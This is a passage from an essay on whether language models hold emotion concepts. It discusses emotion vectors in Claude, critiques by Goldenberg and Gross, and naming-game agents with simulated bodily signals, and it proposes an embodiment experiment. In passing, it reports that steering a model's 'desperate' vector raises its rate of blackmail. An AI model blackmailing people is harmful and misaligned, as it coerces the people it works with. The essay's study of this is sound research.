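A constructionist might reply that people also make an instance of desperation by applying a concept. But people apply it to something already there, such as a pounding heart, whereas in the programming session the model applied it to a sentence about its token count. So far as these tests show, the model didn't sense in any other way that it was running low on tokens. It had also learned to represent desperation from text before it had any programming sessions, so the concept can't have been formed originally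 by grouping the model's own episodes.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests that the vectors may not represent emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector that seems to stand for desperation might be capturing part of the model's representation of a situation, such as having little time and one way out. The paper cites an analysis published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. On tasks that models preferred, activity in the emotion vectors correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). According to the analysis, the vectors were tracking engagement, not pleasure.

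If this is right, it is a serious objection to treating the vectors as the model's own emotions, but a weaker objection to the claim that the model has emotion concepts. On Hoemann and colleagues' account, a goal in a situation unites episodes of anger, so a representation of the right kind of situation would be much of what a learner needs.

### Concepts without emotions

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reject the term "functional emotions". They argue that emotions have two functions. The first is to interpret a situation flexibly, so that the same event can frighten one person and excite another. The second is to reorganise how someone deals with the situation. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about the threat and affects what people remember, and these changes last throughout the episode.

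They think Claude partly performs the first function, because it detects emotional significance in context. But a consistent vector for each emotion looks to them more like learned word meaning than like human emotion, because brain patterns for the same emotion vary so much. On the second function, they say the vectors change the model's output as any other feature of the context would. The model's computation has the same fixed structure for every token, with no narrowing of attention and no quicker decisions. They conclude that Sofroniew and colleagues probably found "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts".

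Their point about consistency is weaker than it looks, because the method averages 1,200 stories and would produce one vector per emotion however much the activity varied from story to story. To find out whether the model's activity varies less across sadness stories than people's episodes of sadness do, researchers would have to measure the spread around each average.

Researchers could test the point about reorganisation by steering a model toward "desperate" and checking whether it then gives more weight to the deadline and less to everything else in its context, and whether this lasts. Goldenberg and Gross would accept this kind of evidence. They don't require a body, and they compare the case to a frightened crowd, whose attention narrows although the fear isn't located in any one person. However, they describe the rise to 72 per cent as the result of pushing "desperate" up and "calm"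 down together, but the original study reports the two separately.

They deny that the model has emotions but seem to grant that it has emotion concepts. Some constructionists could accept that, but a defender of the strict view has to say that a semantic representation of a concept is not itself a concept. This is hard to maintain because the vectors function like concepts in some ways. The "terrified" vector responds to a dangerous dose that nobody has called frightening, and when researchers alter such vectors, the model draws different conclusions about what to do.

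She has a better reply in Hoemann and Barrett's claim that the brain builds a concept anew each time and stores no fixed entry for fear. On that account, a fixed direction inside a model is the wrong kind of thing to be an emotion concept. But the model builds a different pattern of activity for each text, and the direction describes only what many of those patterns share. Researchers could also average a person's brain activity over many episodes of fear, and the average wouldn't show that the brain stored a fixed entry.

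### Structure that came from people

Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the resemblance between the model's map of emotions and people's probably reflects the human writing the model learned from. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* raises the same concern to argue for studying a different kind of system, since a language model that says "I" may only be repeating a pattern in human text. Its experiments train pairs of simple agents that start with no language and no concept of self. Each agent sees only its own state and has to coordinate with its partner using only a few meaningless tokens. With no human writing to copy, the agents learned to send messages about their own states and to detect when an echo of a message didn't match what they had sent.

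A model's emotion-related states are inherited from text, which counts against treating them as instances of emotion. If the "desperate" vector leads to blackmail because desperate characters in stories do reckless things, the model may be reproducing a description of desperation without being desperate. This is a much weaker objection to the model's concepts, since constructionists say that people also inherit emotion concepts through language. Unlike the model, people have bodies, and some researchers have tried to give artificial agents a substitute for one.

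### Agents with a simulated body

Early models of this sort had one learner each. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Horii and colleagues, in which an artificial infant learned to recognise a caregiver's emotions from sight, sound and touch. Another, by Hieida and colleagues, combined images with simulated signals from inside a body. In a study of ordinary objects, Hagiwara and colleagues showed that two agents could reach shared categories by exchanging signs, even when some of their senses were missing.

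Zhang and colleagues applied this last approach to emotion, using two agents. One agent received recordings of male actors performing eight states, such as anger, calm and disgust, and the other received recordings of female actors performing the same states. The actors' faces and voices stood in for the agents' own reactions to a shared event. Each agent also received a simulated bodily signal of two changing numbers, one for valence and one for arousal.

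Each agent compresses what it receives into nine numbers, *z*, and sorts the results into clusters. Each cluster has one of nine signs, which mean nothing at the start. The agents then play a naming game. The speaker proposes a sign for the current event, and the listener accepts it with probability

*r* = min(1, *P*(*z* | speaker's sign) / *P*(*z* | listener's current sign))

where *z* is the listener's own compressed observation. Suppose that this observation has a probability density of 0.2 under the listener's current sign. If the density under the proposed sign is 0.1, she accepts the proposal half the time, and if it is 0.3 she always accepts it. She never learns what the speaker sensed. Both agents then adjust their clusters to fit the signs they have settled on, swap roles and repeat.

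The table compares five pairs of agents. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, or how often the two agents chose the same sign. The adjusted Rand index measures the match to the actors' intended emotions. For both, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Bodily signals (agent A / agent B) | Agreement without communication | Agreement after the naming game | Match after the game (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
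| None / none | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.19 / 0.20 |
| Normal / normal | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| Normal / happiness reversed | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
| Normal / weak valence | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| Normal / weak arousal | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.20 |

Without communication, the agents had no signs in common. When they communicated, they agreed moderately well even if their simulated bodies reacted differently, but their compressed representations became hardly any more alike. The listeners' ability to refuse signs that didn't fit what they sensed mattered, because agreement between the two normal agents was only 0.22 when listeners had to accept every sign.

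Of these agents, the one with weak arousal is closest to a thinker with a missing feeling. When it learned alone, it matched the intended emotions barely better than chance (0.09). After it exchanged signs with a partner whose arousal signal was normal, its score rose to 0.20, and it gave angry events their proper sign 53 per cent of the time, up from 31. So signs can partly make up for a weak bodily signal. But the agent still had a face and a voice of its own to attach the signs to. No pair included an agent that received only signs, and the earlier simulation of colour naming lacked one too.

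Zhang and colleagues take the better matches in the pairs with bodily signals as evidence that interoception is important for categorising emotion. Their design can't show this, because they generated each bodily signal from the emotion the actor was performing, which made the signal in effect a noisy copy of the answer. For a happy clip, valence drifted toward 0.9 and arousal toward 0.5, and for a sad one they drifted toward −0.7 and −0.5. This way of generating the signals may also be why reversing the signal for happiness did no harm, since a reversed signal still separates happy clips from most of the others.

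The signal followed a standard equation for a quantity that fluctuates around a target:

*dX* = *θ*(*μ* − *X*) *dt* + *σ* *dW*

*X* is the present value, *μ* is the target, *θ* is the speed of return, and the last term adds random noise. If an agent goes from sad to happy, valence starts at −0.7 with a target of 0.9 and a speed of 2.7. In a time step of 0.1, it rises on average by 2.7 × 1.6 × 0.1, or about 0.43. Unlike a person with their pulse, the agent can't do anything to raise or lower the signal, and nothing happens to the agent if the signal goes very low.

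### Variables that a system has to keep in range

*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* proposes giving models internal variables that they must regulate, as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. A model would monitor its own state, predict how that state will change and act to keep it within limits. Nobody had done this with a model that handles text and images when the paper appeared in 2025, but the paper mentions simpler precedents, including robots with hardware that senses their internal state. In one study, artificial agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's shortage also affected the other.

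*Functional Emotion Without Character* explains why regulation might matter. In a system that has to keep itself going, good and bad states matter to the system itself. A number called "valence" doesn't matter to a program unless something depends on it for that program. The paper also argues that a system can't distinguish visceral disgust from moral disapproval without representing whether a bodily reaction is part of the state. A text-trained model can learn from descriptions that visceral disgust involves nausea and that moral disapproval need not. Whether it must feel nausea itself to sort unlabelled cases is the same question as whether it must feel heaviness to recognise the sister's sad morning.

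### Words and bodies in four combinations

Words and regulated bodily signals can occur together or apart.

| | Regulates bodily signals | Doesn't regulate bodily signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Has words** | Adults | Text-trained models |
| **Has no words** | Infants and animals | Simple regulators, such as a thermostat |

A thermostat belongs in the last cell because it controls the room's temperature, not its own. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does regulate something of its own, which would put it next to the mouse. But few people would say it has half of the concept of fear, so regulating a variable of its own can't be enough for even part of an emotion concept. The system would at least have to use that variable to group episodes.

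On the strict view, only the adults have emotion concepts. The possession view allows that text-trained models might have them too. The partial view also affects the cell below the adults. If relations among words count as part of a concept on their own, felt episodes should too, so an infant who treats two bad feelings as alike would already have part of an emotion concept before understanding any words. This would fit Birch's suggestion that animals learn to categorise their bodily states.

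Comparing adults with current models can't show which view is right, because they differ in nearly everything. A better experiment would start with identical copies of one artificial learner and vary only the factors that differ in the table. Some copies would learn from text alone. Others would learn from the same text while also running a simulated body, whose energy and warmth they had to maintain through their own actions. Signals from the body would reach them through a separate channel, not as sentences. These signals would have to depend on the body's needs, and never on an emotion label, to avoid the problem in Zhang and colleagues' study.

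Two more groups would show the source of any benefit. One would receive bodily signals recorded from another learner, which would have a normal pattern but no connection with its own situation. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* used this kind of control for its agents' echoes. The other group would read its own signals as text, such as "energy 12 per cent". Researchers would then test all the learners on unfamiliar circumstances, like the untied knot, and on bodily states, like the heavy morning.

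If the learners that sensed their own signals did better than every other group on the bodily cases, but no better on the circumstances, that would support the partial view. If they did better on both, the body would matter more than the partial view suggests, which would favor the strict view. If reading the signals as text worked just as well, the benefit would come from the information rather than the way the learner received it, as a defender of the possession view would expect. It would also support the possession view if no group did better than the text-only learners.

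The hard part would be connecting the simulated body with human words. People who write that grief feels heavy have human bodies, and low energy in a simulated body may have little to do with what they mean. A learner might acquire a good signal for its own shortages and never link it with the word "heavy". Parents help children link feelings with words by naming the children's feelings, and the learner would probably need people to talk to it about its states as they changed.
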